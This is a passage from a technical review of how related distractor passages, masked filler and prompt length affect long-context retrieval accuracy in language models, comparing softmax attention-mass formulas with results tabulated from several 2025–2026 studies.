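As $p$ rises, the denominator grows linearly, because each related passage that replaces filler adds the same amount to it. Its reciprocal therefore falls quickly at first and then levels off. Gao and colleagues prove this by showing that whenever $m_r$ is smaller than $m_f$, the first derivative is negative and the second is positive, so the curve is convex. When the distractors dominate the denominator, only the gap $m_f - m_r$ determines the shape.

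Their printed formula has a 1 where $T_E$ should be, in both the numerator and the denominator. They justify this by noting that the evidence is short compared with the distractors, but the comparison should use the distractors' length after multiplication by $e^{-m}$, which can be tiny. For example, with 125 tokens of evidence, 128,000 distractor tokens, and margins of 2.5 over related passages and 8.3 over filler, all the filler counts for no more than 32 tokens of evidence.

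| Share of related passages | Evidence term | Filler term | Related term | Mass on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 125 | 32 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 125 | 31 | 105 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 125 | 29 | 1,051 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 125 | 0 | 10,507 | 0.01 |

Even with no related passages, the printed version would give the evidence an attention mass of only 0.03. The curve bends in both versions, but only in the corrected one does the head attend strongly to the evidence at the start. In that version, the first related passage takes about 59 times as much mass from the evidence as one added once their share has reached 10%.

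### The margins measured in Llama

The margins in this example are typical of what Gao and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B on prompts that mixed filler with related passages. For each proportion of related passages, they used 50 questions to choose retrieval heads and the other 150 to measure margins from the last position of the prompt. The evidence scored about 2 to 3 higher than related passages and about 7 to 10 higher than filler. The difference between these two margins averaged 5.83, so a token in a related passage adds about 340 times as much to the softmax denominator as a filler token. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average difference was 6.52.

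These measurements support the account's first claim, that related text gets a score much closer to the evidence's than filler does, but they are less reliable as inputs to the formula.

One weakness is that the formula gives every token its passage's mean score, while softmax works on single tokens. Tokens scoring 0 and 6 have the same mean as two tokens scoring 3, but the first pair adds about ten times as much to the denominator. This error would cancel if all passages had the same spread of scores, but they probably don't, because the evidence and related passages contain names and dates that may score higher than the words around them, while the filler repeats the same few sentences. The computed masses are therefore illustrations rather than estimates of what Llama's heads do.

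The way Gao and colleagues chose heads raises another doubt. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) chooses heads by the attention mass that flows from the question to the evidence. Gao and colleagues adapted this method, but in prompts of 128,000 tokens some attention weights became too small for the computer's arithmetic, so they ranked heads by raw scores instead. Raw scores aren't comparable between heads, because only the differences within a head affect its weights. The wide margins over filler suggest that the chosen heads do favour the evidence. But Zhang and colleagues also found that removing 32 of their own heads from Llama-3.1-8B made the model fail almost completely at the needle test, and that result may not extend to heads chosen by raw score.

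The gap also narrowed as related passages accumulated, from 8.0 at a share of 1% to 4.1 at 90%. Gao and colleagues take this as support for their account, because it means the first related passages have the greatest advantage over filler. But the narrowing adds little to their case. The margin over related passages stayed within about one unit, so most of the narrowing must come from filler, which by then contributes almost nothing to the denominator.

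### Does accuracy follow the computed mass?

Accuracy follows the computed mass only loosely. In the example, two-fifths of the total fall in mass happens by the time related passages reach a share of 1%, where Llama had lost only 1.5 of the 25 points it eventually lost on Natural Questions. At 100% the computed mass is 0.01, yet Llama still answered 62% of the questions correctly. Memory explains some of this, since a model may know the answer without reading the passage. In *AttnComp* (2025), which describes a method for shortening retrieved text, the same Llama model answered 23.6% of Natural Questions with no documents at all. The samples and the grading differ, but the gap between 24% and 62% suggests that the evidence still helped a great deal. Either the heads gave the evidence far more mass than the formula implies, or the readout can work with very little mass.

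A curve in which the first related passages do the most harm is also weak evidence for softmax in particular, because many processes produce that shape. Suppose each related passage has a 2% chance of containing a statement that fools the model, whatever the attention weights are. The chance that a prompt contains at least one such statement is then 18% with ten related passages, 87% with a hundred, and nearly 100% with a thousand. The harm levels off as passages are added, just as it does under the softmax formula.

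A sharper test holds the number of related passages fixed and adds filler. With 50 related passages, the formula gives the evidence a mass of 0.19 in a prompt of 8,000 tokens and 0.18 in one of 128,000. The accuracy tables of Gao and colleagues contain this comparison, because about 50 related passages make up 80% of the shorter prompt and 5% of the longer one. The figures are accuracies (%) on Natural Questions, and each heading names what filled the rest of the prompt.

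| Prompt length | Share of related passages | Llama-3.1-8B, filler | Llama-3.1-8B, random | Qwen2.5-7B, filler | Qwen3-Next-80B, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 80% | 80.5 | 83.0 | 66.5 | 87.0 |
| 16K | 40% | 79.5 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 86.5 |
| 32K | 20% | 79.5 | 81.0 | 58.5 | 88.0 |
| 64K | 10% | 77.5 | 78.5 | 65.0 | 87.0 |
| 128K | 5% | 76.0 | 71.0 | 42.5 | 87.0 |

Sixteen times as much text made no difference in the largest model. Llama lost 4.5 points when the added text was filler, which is close to what the formula implies, and 12 points when it was random Wikipedia passages. Qwen2.5-7B held up fairly well to 64,000 tokens and then dropped sharply. With filler, Llama's loss over the same range was 2 points on TriviaQA, but 7 on PopQA and 14.5 on HotpotQA, more than the formula implies. So the number of related passages explains much, but not all, of the loss in these mixes.

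### Removing passages instead of adding them

The evidence that fits the formula least well comes from the same paper. Deleting distractors also shortens the prompt, so Gao and colleagues used a pair of filters to separate the effect of removing distractors from the effect of shortening the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

- The first filter started from about 102,000 tokens of related passages and 26,000 of random ones, and removed only related passages until 27,000 tokens remained, 3% of them related.
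- The second started from the opposite mix and removed only random passages, ending at the same length with 97% related.

Removing related passages and removing random ones improved accuracy about equally until the prompt had shrunk to about 47,000 tokens. Below that length, removing related passages helped more. If random passages score as low as filler, the equal gains contradict the formula, which predicts a large gain from removing related passages and almost none from removing random ones.

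The main accuracy tables quantify this pattern because they include mixes that match both filters, with about 26,000 tokens of one kind held constant. The accuracies here are Llama's averages (%) over the four datasets. The masses come from the corrected formula, using the filler's margin of 8.3 for random passages.

| Prompt length | Accuracy, related removed | Computed mass | Accuracy, random removed | Computed mass |
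|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128K | 63.4 | 0.015 | 64.5 | 0.056 |
| 64K | 70.6 | 0.038 | 73.4 | 0.056 |
| 32K | 77.8 | 0.190 | 73.6 | 0.056 |

Halving the prompt by removing random passages raised accuracy by about 9 points, although the computed mass did not change. The starting accuracies don't match the computed mass either. They are nearly the same for both mixes, although one has almost four times the computed mass of the other.

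Random passages may compete for attention much more strongly than filler does. Although Gao and colleagues measured margins only over filler and related passages, their accuracy results suggest a difference. In a 128,000-token prompt with no related passages, Qwen2.5-7B answered 81.0% of TriviaQA questions correctly when the evidence was surrounded by filler and 42.5% when it was surrounded by random passages. Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 70.0% to 49.0%, about as low as with related passages alone, but its accuracy on PopQA did not fall.

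Setting the margin over random passages to 3 instead of 8.3 reproduces the filtering pattern. Removing related passages then raises the computed mass from 0.013 to 0.027 and 0.065, and removing random ones raises it from 0.017 to 0.030 and 0.049. But with this margin, random passages compete almost as hard as related ones, so swapping one for the other should barely matter. The curve for mixes of the two should be nearly straight, with a drop ratio of about 0.15 in mass. Llama's average accuracy in those mixes at 128,000 tokens fell from 79.4% with no related passages to 67.9% at a share of 10% and 65.6% at 100%, a drop ratio of 0.84. No single margin over random passages fits both results, unless accuracy depends on mass in a very unusual way.

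Direct measurements of attention also suggest that the margin is larger than that. *AttnComp* gave Llama-3.1-8B sets of 20 documents and measured how much attention 16 heads in one middle layer gave to the first token, where spare weight collects. The amount was similar whether the documents ranked 1 to 20, 41 to 60 or 81 to 100 in a search for the question, but it rose substantially when the documents were random. Those heads therefore put less weight on random documents than on poorly ranked search results. Random passages could still score higher than filler, but they are unlikely to score nearly as high as related ones.

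Gao and colleagues argue instead that a moderate share of related passages already causes most of the loss in accuracy, and that beyond this point accuracy improves mainly when the prompt gets shorter. When they shortened prompts while keeping the related share at 20%, 50% or 80%, accuracy rose and the three curves largely overlapped. The formula also predicts a rise, because a shorter prompt with the same share has fewer related passages. But it gives the 20% mix more than three times the mass of the 80% mix at every length, whereas measured accuracy differed little between them.

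Their reading fits the data better than a smaller margin does, but it requires a second cause, because length must then do some harm that the computed mass leaves out. Researchers dispute whether length alone can do this. One possible cause is a loss of attention mass that leaves the ranking of passages intact. In *DySCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a path through a long list of links, where each step requires finding one particular link. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%, and the mass that retrieval heads placed on the right link fell with it. Yet those heads still ranked it among the top 5% of links at most steps. If mass falls in this way, removing any text will restore some of it. However, the longer lists also contained more near-copies, like the longer transaction logs of Bansal and colleagues, so the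 test does not isolate the effect of length. The right link may also have dropped in rank while staying in the top 5%, which in a list of a thousand links includes fifty.

### Changing the passages at a fixed length

Replacing distractors instead of deleting them is a cleaner way to separate their effect from that of length. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) did this in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*. They tested two small models, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on SQuAD, a dataset whose answers are short spans of Wikipedia text. Each prompt held 20 snippets of 50 words, about 1,500 tokens in all, and one snippet was the evidence. In the hard version, the other 19 were the passages that BM25 ranked highest for the question. The control version replaced 15 of those 19 with real passages from far down the ranking. They excluded any distractor that contained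 the answer.

Adding 19 related snippets to the evidence cut the share of questions that Phi-2 answered exactly right from 52.5% to 24.5%, and Qwen's share from 51.5% to 22.0%. Swapping in the 15 low-ranked passages recovered part of the loss. In the table of gains, "answer included" means the right answer appears somewhere in the output, and F1 gives partial credit, from 0 to 1, for words the output shares with the right answer.

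| Model | Measure | Gain | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Exact match | 6.0 points | 1.0 to 11.0 | 0.036 |
| Phi-2 | Answer included | 7.0 points | 1.0 to 13.0 | 0.027 |
| Phi-2 | F1 | 0.057 | 0.016 to 0.099 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Exact match | 4.5 points | −0.5 to 9.5 | 0.136 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Answer included | 9.0 points | 2.5 to 15.5 | 0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | F1 | 0.068 | 0.015 to 0.122 | 0.012 |

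Five of the six intervals exclude zero, so the content of the distractors matters even when their number and length stay the same. But the swap recovered only about a fifth of the loss in exact match for Phi-2 and less for Qwen. Under the formula, with the margins from Llama, the swap would raise the evidence's mass from 0.39 to 0.75, which should recover more of the loss. The four related snippets left in the prompt may account for some of the remaining loss, which would fit the steep start of Gao and colleagues' curves. The low-ranked passages may also compete more strongly than filler does. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because it has no version with 19 low-ranked passages.

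The effect nearly vanished with 80-word snippets, which Repantis and colleagues tested only on Qwen. Exact match did not improve, and F1 rose by 0.020. There was little to recover, since 19 related snippets had lowered exact match only from 31.0% to 29.5%. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer snippets keep more of the text that supports the answer, which makes the evidence easier to tell apart from the rest. The softmax formula alone doesn't explain the change, because lengthening every passage equally doesn't change the mass on the evidence. The margin would have to grow, which is possible if the extra words change the keys. Whatever the cause, the size of the effect depends heavily on how the experimenter divides the text.

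The effect is smaller still when the added passages are whole documents. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models 270 questions about long documents and added two or four other documents, either on the same topic or drawn from other questions' sets. With four added, GPT-5-mini scored 70.7% among related documents and 74.8% among unrelated ones. With two added, it scored 73.7% and 76.7%. The pooled difference is statistically significant (p = 0.016). Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 showed no consistent gap. The median prompt with related documents was also longer than the one with unrelated documents, by 11% in characters with two added and 6% with four. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate topic from length in differences this small. They also excluded documents that shared too many words with the source, which would have removed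 the closest near-copies.

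## Is length or competition to blame, and does attention predict the error?

The related passages in a prompt explained only part of the loss in accuracy, and the obvious other explanation is length itself. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by hiding the added text from the model's attention. The hidden text could not take weight from the evidence, but accuracy still fell.

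### Hiding the added text

They split short problems into evidence and a question and inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the two. In one task, VarSum, the evidence lists the values of 50 variables and the question asks for the sum of three. The other problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and HumanEval (programming). They mainly tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

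In separate runs, the researchers asked each model to recite the evidence and question word for word before answering. With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays between the evidence and the question, Llama recited 97% of the MMLU problems perfectly, the same share as without filler, but its answers were 24.2 points less accurate. Recitation scores fell in other cases, by 17 points for Llama on VarSum and by 28.9 points for Mistral on MMLU.

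They then replaced the essays with spaces, moved the spaces in front of the evidence, or masked the filler. Masking stops every later token from attending to the filler but leaves the evidence as far from the question as before. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of each kind of filler. Each loss is relative to that experiment's baseline, and the baselines differ by up to about 6 points.

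| Model and task | Accuracy without filler (%) | Essays | Spaces | Spaces before the evidence | Masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, VarSum | 97.0 | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 86.1 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 62.8 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3 | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |
| Mistral, VarSum | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.0 | 17.0 | 34.0 |
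| Mistral, GSM8K | 64.5 | 34.2 | 30.0 | 7.9 | 15.1 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 53.8 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | 34.8 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 7.9 |

Masked filler receives no attention weight, so neither dispersion over the filler nor near-copies within it can explain the last column. But some competition remains in VarSum, because the 47 variables outside the question are near-copies of the three in it and are not masked. Under rotary position encoding, a gap of 30,000 positions changes the margins between these variables and may reverse some of them. Du and colleagues analysed this risk in their 2026 proofs. Length could therefore cause errors through competition even when the filler is masked.

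Spaces before the evidence must cause errors in another way. They don't change the distance between the evidence and the question, so the attention scores between the two stay the same in the first layer. The errors must come from attention to the spaces, or to the first tokens of the text, which are now much further away. The effect of "length alone" therefore has at least two different causes.

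Three commercial models were generally more robust to 30,000 spaces. GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and none on VarSum, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. Claude, however, lost 67.6 points on MMLU. Claude's published VarSum results are identical to its HumanEval results at every length, which suggests a copying error.

### The same filler, visible and masked

A masked prompt differs from an ordinary long prompt in more than length. Liu therefore compared the same filler masked and visible, using the task with the secret code of the river. Each prompt contains the evidence at a random depth and ends with the question and the first words of the answer. Liu then measures the probability that the model gives to the correct number. Every trial has four versions:

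- The *short* version contains only the evidence and the question.
- The *neutral* version adds random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.
- The *competing* version adds statements in the same template as the evidence, each about a noun drawn at random from a list of 51.
- The *masked* version hides the filler but preserves all positions. The first tokens stay visible, so the attention sink remains.

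The loss is $\log(p_{\text{short}}/p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct number in the longer version. It is measured in nats, and a loss of one nat means the probability has fallen by a factor of 2.7. Liu tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B, OLMo-2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B on prompts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, and on prompts of up to 32,768 tokens where a model's limit allowed. The results below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B at the longest setting.

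| Version | Median loss (nats) | Share of the original probability left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 0.004 | 99.6% | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Neutral, masked | 1.20 | 30% | 0.48 to 0.54 |
| Competing | 4.76 | 0.9% | 0.11 to 0.21 |

For neutral filler, the losses cover only numbers, while the accuracies cover all three kinds of filler. The accuracy range for competing statements covers prompts from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With numbers as filler, accuracy fell by 46 points when they were masked and did not fall when they were left visible.

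The evidence is equally far from the question in the visible and masked versions, so distance alone cannot explain the difference. Liu attributes it to a gap in the position sequence, which models never encounter in training. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024) found that the length of text a model can use depends on how often training included distances that long. But visible filler involves the same rare distances and did no harm here. The missing text between the evidence and the question seems to cause the problem, which makes masking a poor measure of how much ordinary length harms performance.

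This result has exceptions. Qwen2.5-0.5B lost only 0.1 to 0.4 nats with masking, and OLMo lost 0.57 nats with visible neutral filler at just 2,048 tokens. More importantly, looking up a code is easier than solving a problem. When Liu repeated the masking experiment on 1,000 MMLU questions, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens, but the experiment did not test visible neutral filler at that length for comparison. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with visible neutral filler, 53.9% with masked filler and 36.0% with spaces.

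Spaces evidently affect this model, although Du and colleagues chose them as the least distracting filler. Their essays are closer to ordinary unrelated text, and lowered Llama's MMLU score by 24.2 points. Length may therefore harm reasoning while barely affecting simple lookup, and Liu accepts that both accounts could be true.

Models that read images show a similar mixture. *Back to the Question* (2026) replaced distracting images with black ones of the same size, which kept the number and positions of the image tokens the same. In three models, the content of the distracting images accounted for 69 to 81% of the lost accuracy, averaged over several benchmarks, and the black images caused the rest.

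Stronger models may lose little accuracy on such tasks. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) removed only irrelevant text from the prompts of BABILong, a long-context benchmark. Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models gained 8.3 and 10.4 points, but Opus and GPT-5.5 gained less than 2 because they already scored near the maximum. Removing distractors also shortens the prompt, so the gains could come from less competition, shorter length, or both.

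### How well does attention mass predict the loss?

In every trial, Liu also measured the attention mass on the evidence, $a^*$, which is the weight that the last token of the prompt gives to all the evidence tokens, averaged over the eight retrieval heads. Across the models, it fell from 0.51–0.77 in the short prompts to 0.17–0.31 among competing statements.

Liu then fitted straight lines predicting the loss from $\log(1/a^*)$ and, separately, from the logarithm of prompt length, using prompts of 512 to 2,048 tokens. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in loss that a line accounts for. The last column expresses the slope as the share of the correct answer's probability that remains when attention mass halves.

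| Model | Trials | $R^2$, attention | $R^2$, length | Slope on $\log(1/a^*)$ | Probability left after halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32,318 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 1.40 | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40,632 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 2.22 | 21% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 9,325 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 1.68 | 31% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 42,005 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 3.97 | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,193 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 2.75 | 15% |

Attention mass explains 35 to 58% of the variation, against 2 to 8% for length. The comparison somewhat favours attention, because length varied only by a factor of four, which limits how much it could explain. Adding 32,000 neutral tokens barely reduced performance, which is better evidence that length matters little in this task.

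Part of the fit also reflects the difference between prompts with and without a rival statement. Because the nouns are drawn at random, only some competing prompts contain a rival, and both attention and loss change sharply when one is present. Every prompt from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens contained at least one rival, so this difference does not affect the fit in that range. Among those prompts, attention still explained 32% of the variation for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 33% for Llama-3.2-3B, while length explained 2% and 3%, respectively.

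The measured slopes are all above 1, so the probability of the right answer falls faster than the attention mass on the evidence. In the simplest case, halving the mass would halve the probability, and every slope would be 1. But in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stays near zero until $a^*$ has dropped to about 0.35, half its value in a short prompt. In the simplest case, the loss would have reached 0.69 nats by then.

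A readout that compares the support for different codes would produce this shape. Suppose the heads put a mass of 0.70 on the evidence in a short prompt, and a single rival takes some of that mass. Suppose also that the model's final score for each code is 20 times the mass supporting it (the 20 is only for illustration), and that a final softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If the evidence has mass $a$ and the rival has mass $b$, the odds of the right code are $e^{20(a-b)}$.

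| Mass on the evidence | Mass on the rival | Loss if the chance follows the mass | Loss with a comparing readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 2.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.03 | 4.02 |

When the evidence has clearly more attention mass than its rival, losing some of it has almost no effect. Near a tie, a small shift in attention changes the answer. The rival's mass then matters as much as the evidence's, but $a^*$ measures only the evidence's. If five rivals with different codes had 0.08 each, a mass of 0.30 on the evidence would give a loss of only 0.06 in this model, instead of 2.13. This may be one reason $a^*$ leaves about half the variation in loss unexplained.

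The correlation also doesn't establish the direction of cause. Once $\log(1/a^*)$ is known, the number of rivals adds at most 0.04 to $R^2$. This would be expected if rivals caused errors by drawing attention away, but also if earlier layers had already selected a rival and attention in the eight heads merely reflected that selection. Liu did not alter attention to see whether the answer changed, though later experiments do.

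### Would an ideal reader also have to guess?

If a prompt gives two codes for the river and nothing in it shows which is correct, even a perfect reader could only guess which one the experimenter recorded as the answer. Some of the loss that Liu measured is therefore unavoidable.

If the statements are interchangeable, the lowest possible expected loss is $\log(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of rivals. Each of the $n+1$ statements is equally likely to be the one that the experimenter counts as evidence, so the expected loss is the average of $-\log p_i$ over their codes. The codes' probabilities add up to at most one, so this average is smallest when each code gets probability $1/(n+1)$.

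The table compares this floor with the mean losses of Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens. The last column describes a reader that strongly favours one code, chosen without regard to which is correct, and splits the remaining probability evenly among the others. It gives the probability this reader would need to assign to its favoured code to produce the measured loss.

| Rivals | Even guess, $\log(n+1)$ | Measured loss | Probability on the favourite |
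|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 | – |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.37 | 93% |
| 2 | 1.10 | 2.24 | 93% |
| 3 | 1.39 | 2.48 | 89% |
| 4 | 1.61 | 2.71 | 86% |
| 5 | 1.79 | 3.26 | 90% |

Between 49 and 59% of the measured loss is therefore unavoidable whenever a rival is present. The rest could occur even if the model found every statement, because choosing one arbitrarily with about 90% confidence would produce the same loss. The comparing readout would turn a small lead into that much confidence. With a factor of 20, a difference of 0.13 in attention mass is enough for 93% confidence.

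Accuracy in the shorter prompts supports the same conclusion. When at least one rival was present, the five models were right in 25 to 52% of trials. A rough calculation from the average number of rivals at each length suggests that choosing at random among the evidence and its rivals would be right about a third of the time. Results from longer prompts are harder to interpret. At 32,000 tokens, there were about 50 rivals on average, so random choice would be right about 2% of the time, but Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 11% of the time. No rule for choosing among interchangeable statements could average 11%, so something about the evidence, perhaps its placement, may have distinguished it from its rivals.

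The objection also weakens the evidence from attention. If $n$ rivals tie with the evidence, softmax gives each statement an equal share, and on the simplest reading the loss should be exactly $\log(n+1)$, the same as an ideal guesser's. Attention that shifts away from the evidence as rivals are added could therefore be a sensible response to an ambiguous prompt, and these trials can't distinguish that from a failure to retrieve.

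Studies of contradictory prompts support the view that models choose an answer confidently but arbitrarily. Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, put three incompatible answers to a question about an invented place into Wikipedia text. The models almost always settled on one. In eight open models, stating an answer five times instead of once multiplied the odds that the model preferred it by 2.3 to 63. The answer's position and even the spelling of the invented names also affected which answer the models preferred. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) paired a correct biomedical document with an incorrect one. All six models were more accurate when the correct document came first, and the difference was statistically significant for five of them.

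Ideally, a model would report both answers, but Liu's prompt begins the answer with "The secret code of the river is", which leaves little room for that. Models seldom report a conflict even when they can. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026) gave 12 models two names for the same post in about 1,000 words of news. GPT-5.2 gave just one name in all 2,400 queries. The prompt had asked for only the full name, but most conflicts still went unmentioned in a smaller test without that instruction. *Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) asked a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to describe any disagreement before answering, and the model did so in 35.3% of 1,500 cases. Failing to mention a conflict is a fault, but the model may still have retrieved both statements correctly.

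Trials without rivals avoid the ambiguity, because only one statement gives a code for the river. In those trials, the mean loss was between 0.02 and 0.34 nats across Liu's five models, and accuracy was at least 0.97. With at least one rival, the mean loss was 9 to 110 times as high. Near-copies such as the code of the lake did little damage by themselves, and the number of these explicit distractors, which ranged from none to five, explained at most 0.3% of the variation in loss. When there were no rivals, attention mass explained only 2 to 10% of the variation, partly because there was little loss to explain.

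Every competing prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained a rival, so Liu's data cannot show whether thousands of statements about other nouns would eventually cause errors too. Gao and colleagues found that related Wikipedia passages lowered accuracy without containing the answer, but they did not relate attention to error trial by trial. A direct test would combine the two approaches by keeping rivals in the prompt, marking one statement as correct (for instance, by saying that it replaces the others), and measuring attention and error together.

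## Which wrong passages do the most damage?

In Liu's shorter prompts, statements that matched the evidence only in format did almost no harm. Ghaffari and colleagues tested many more of these statements and compared them with other kinds of distractor. They gave models 300 short records about characters from well-known fantasy series, about 20,000 tokens in all, and asked a question that only one record answered, such as "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?" The model had to return the answer (Dragonstone) and cite the record that contained it.

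### Topic, format and name

The other 299 records were of one of four kinds:

- *Unrelated* records were catalogue notes about objects, such as a dragon egg.
- *Same-topic* records gave other facts from the same fictional world, about battles or family lines, for example.
- *Same-format* records used the evidence's exact template, "Authoritative record: X's castle is Y", for other characters.
- *Same-surname* records used that template for characters who share the surname, such as Robert and Renly Baratheon.

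Ghaffari and colleagues padded the records to equal length and placed the evidence equally often at the beginning, middle and end. The table gives each model's accuracy, with the number of completed calls in brackets.

| Distractors | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1.000 (51) | 1.000 (60) | 1.00 (about 22) |
| Same topic | 1.000 (36) | 1.000 (60) | 1.00 (about 20) |
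| Same format | 0.889 (36) | 0.967 (60) | about 0.85 (about 16) |
| Same surname | 1.000 (32) | 0.983 (60) | about 0.89 (about 14) |

GPT-4.1 completed all 240 calls. 85 of Claude's 240 calls failed, mostly because of rate limits and timeouts, and Gemma's service rejected 96% of 1,840 calls as too long. Claude's calls failed more often on longer prompts, so the completed ones may under-represent the hardest cases.

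The only statistically significant difference from the unrelated records is Claude's drop of 11.1 points with same-format records (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 22.2). Even this result is fragile, because it comes from four wrong answers in 36. The researchers calculated the interval by resampling the questions, and it would have reached zero with three wrong answers instead of four. An exact test on the same four errors gives p = 0.125.

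The surname result is odd because same-surname records share everything with the evidence that same-format records do, plus part of the name. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that the models can still tell the records apart by first name. That could explain why a shared surname does no harm, but not why it would make the task easier. Chance is a simpler explanation. If Claude's four errors had fallen at random among the 68 completed calls with these two kinds of record, all four would have involved same-format records about 7% of the time. GPT-4.1 made two errors with one kind and one with the other. The study therefore gives little reason to rank format above names, though it does suggest that a shared topic alone is nearly harmless in simple lookup. The models may also have known some of the answers already, since the characters are famous.

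The citations suggest that the two models made different kinds of error. Claude cited the right record in 88.9% of the same-format calls, the same as its accuracy, so it probably picked the wrong record when it failed. GPT-4.1 cited the right record every time, including the three times it answered wrongly. Competition for attention explains Claude's errors more easily than GPT-4.1's, which look like failures to read the answer out of the right record. But the models write these citations themselves, so they don't directly measure attention, and GPT-4.1 gave only three wrong answers.

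### A different value for the thing asked about

The same researchers found a much larger effect in Gemma-3-4B when the distractors contradicted the evidence. In their secret-code test, generic filler caused no errors, even at 400 sentences, and neither did numbers under another label, such as "backup code". When the other sentences repeated the evidence word for word except for the numbers, accuracy was 0% with 20 of them, 7% with 50 and 0% with 100.

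They then kept the number of distractors at fifty and varied how many were these identically worded decoys. Each setting had 15 trials. The last column gives the accuracy of a reader that finds every code and picks one at random, which is $1/(k+1)$ for $k$ decoys.

| Decoys among fifty distractors | Correct answers | Accuracy | Even guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
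| 2 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 35 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Ghaffari and colleagues conclude from the steep start and low plateau that a few confusable decoys cause most of the damage, which supports the use of an effective number of distractors in their theorem. But guessing uniformly at random produces the same shape. In the 120 trials with decoys, a guesser would be right about 21.5 times on average, and Gemma was right 26 times, which is well within chance.

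Ambiguity explains much of the loss in Liu's trials and could explain all of it here, because nothing in the prompt marks one code as correct. Gemma did about as well as any reader could. The result is compatible with the softmax account, but it can't show that retrieval failed.

A smaller test with GPT-4o was meant to avoid this problem. The researchers hid a fact in text from a novel, along with several similarly phrased decoys, and the surrounding story was supposed to show which value the question referred to. GPT-4o was right in all ten trials with 100 sentences, and in eight of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000 sentences. All six wrong answers were decoy values, so the model confused the statements rather than inventing an answer.

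The formula from the extreme-value theorem fits these results only if accuracy levels off at 78%. In the theorem, this is the accuracy left once the evidence has lost its attention weight. A model guessing among several decoys would score far below 78%, so the fit doesn't support the mechanism.

### Passages that seem to answer the question

Distractors can also offer a wrong answer while leaving the right one clear. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly single passages mislead a model. They give the model a question $q$ and one passage $p$ that lacks the answer, and tell it to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't answer the question. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

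$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

A value of 0 means that the model reliably rejects the passage, and a value of 1 means that it always tries to answer. The measurement takes little compute because the model processes the prompt without generating any text. The researchers first discarded any passage that contained the correct answer or implied it, according to a separate model.

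Some of the passages came from a search of Wikipedia. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote others, in four styles:

- *Related topic:* for a question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth, the passage gives his son's.
- *Hypothetical:* the passage describes an imagined situation in which the answer would be different.
- *Negation:* the passage mentions a wrong answer but denies it.
- *Uncertain:* the passage gives a wrong answer with a warning that it may not be true.

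Passages on a related topic were the least distracting of the four types of passage, and uncertain statements were generally the most. Top-ranked search results were more distracting still. For about half the questions, the highest-ranked irrelevant search result was at least as distracting as any passage from the other methods.

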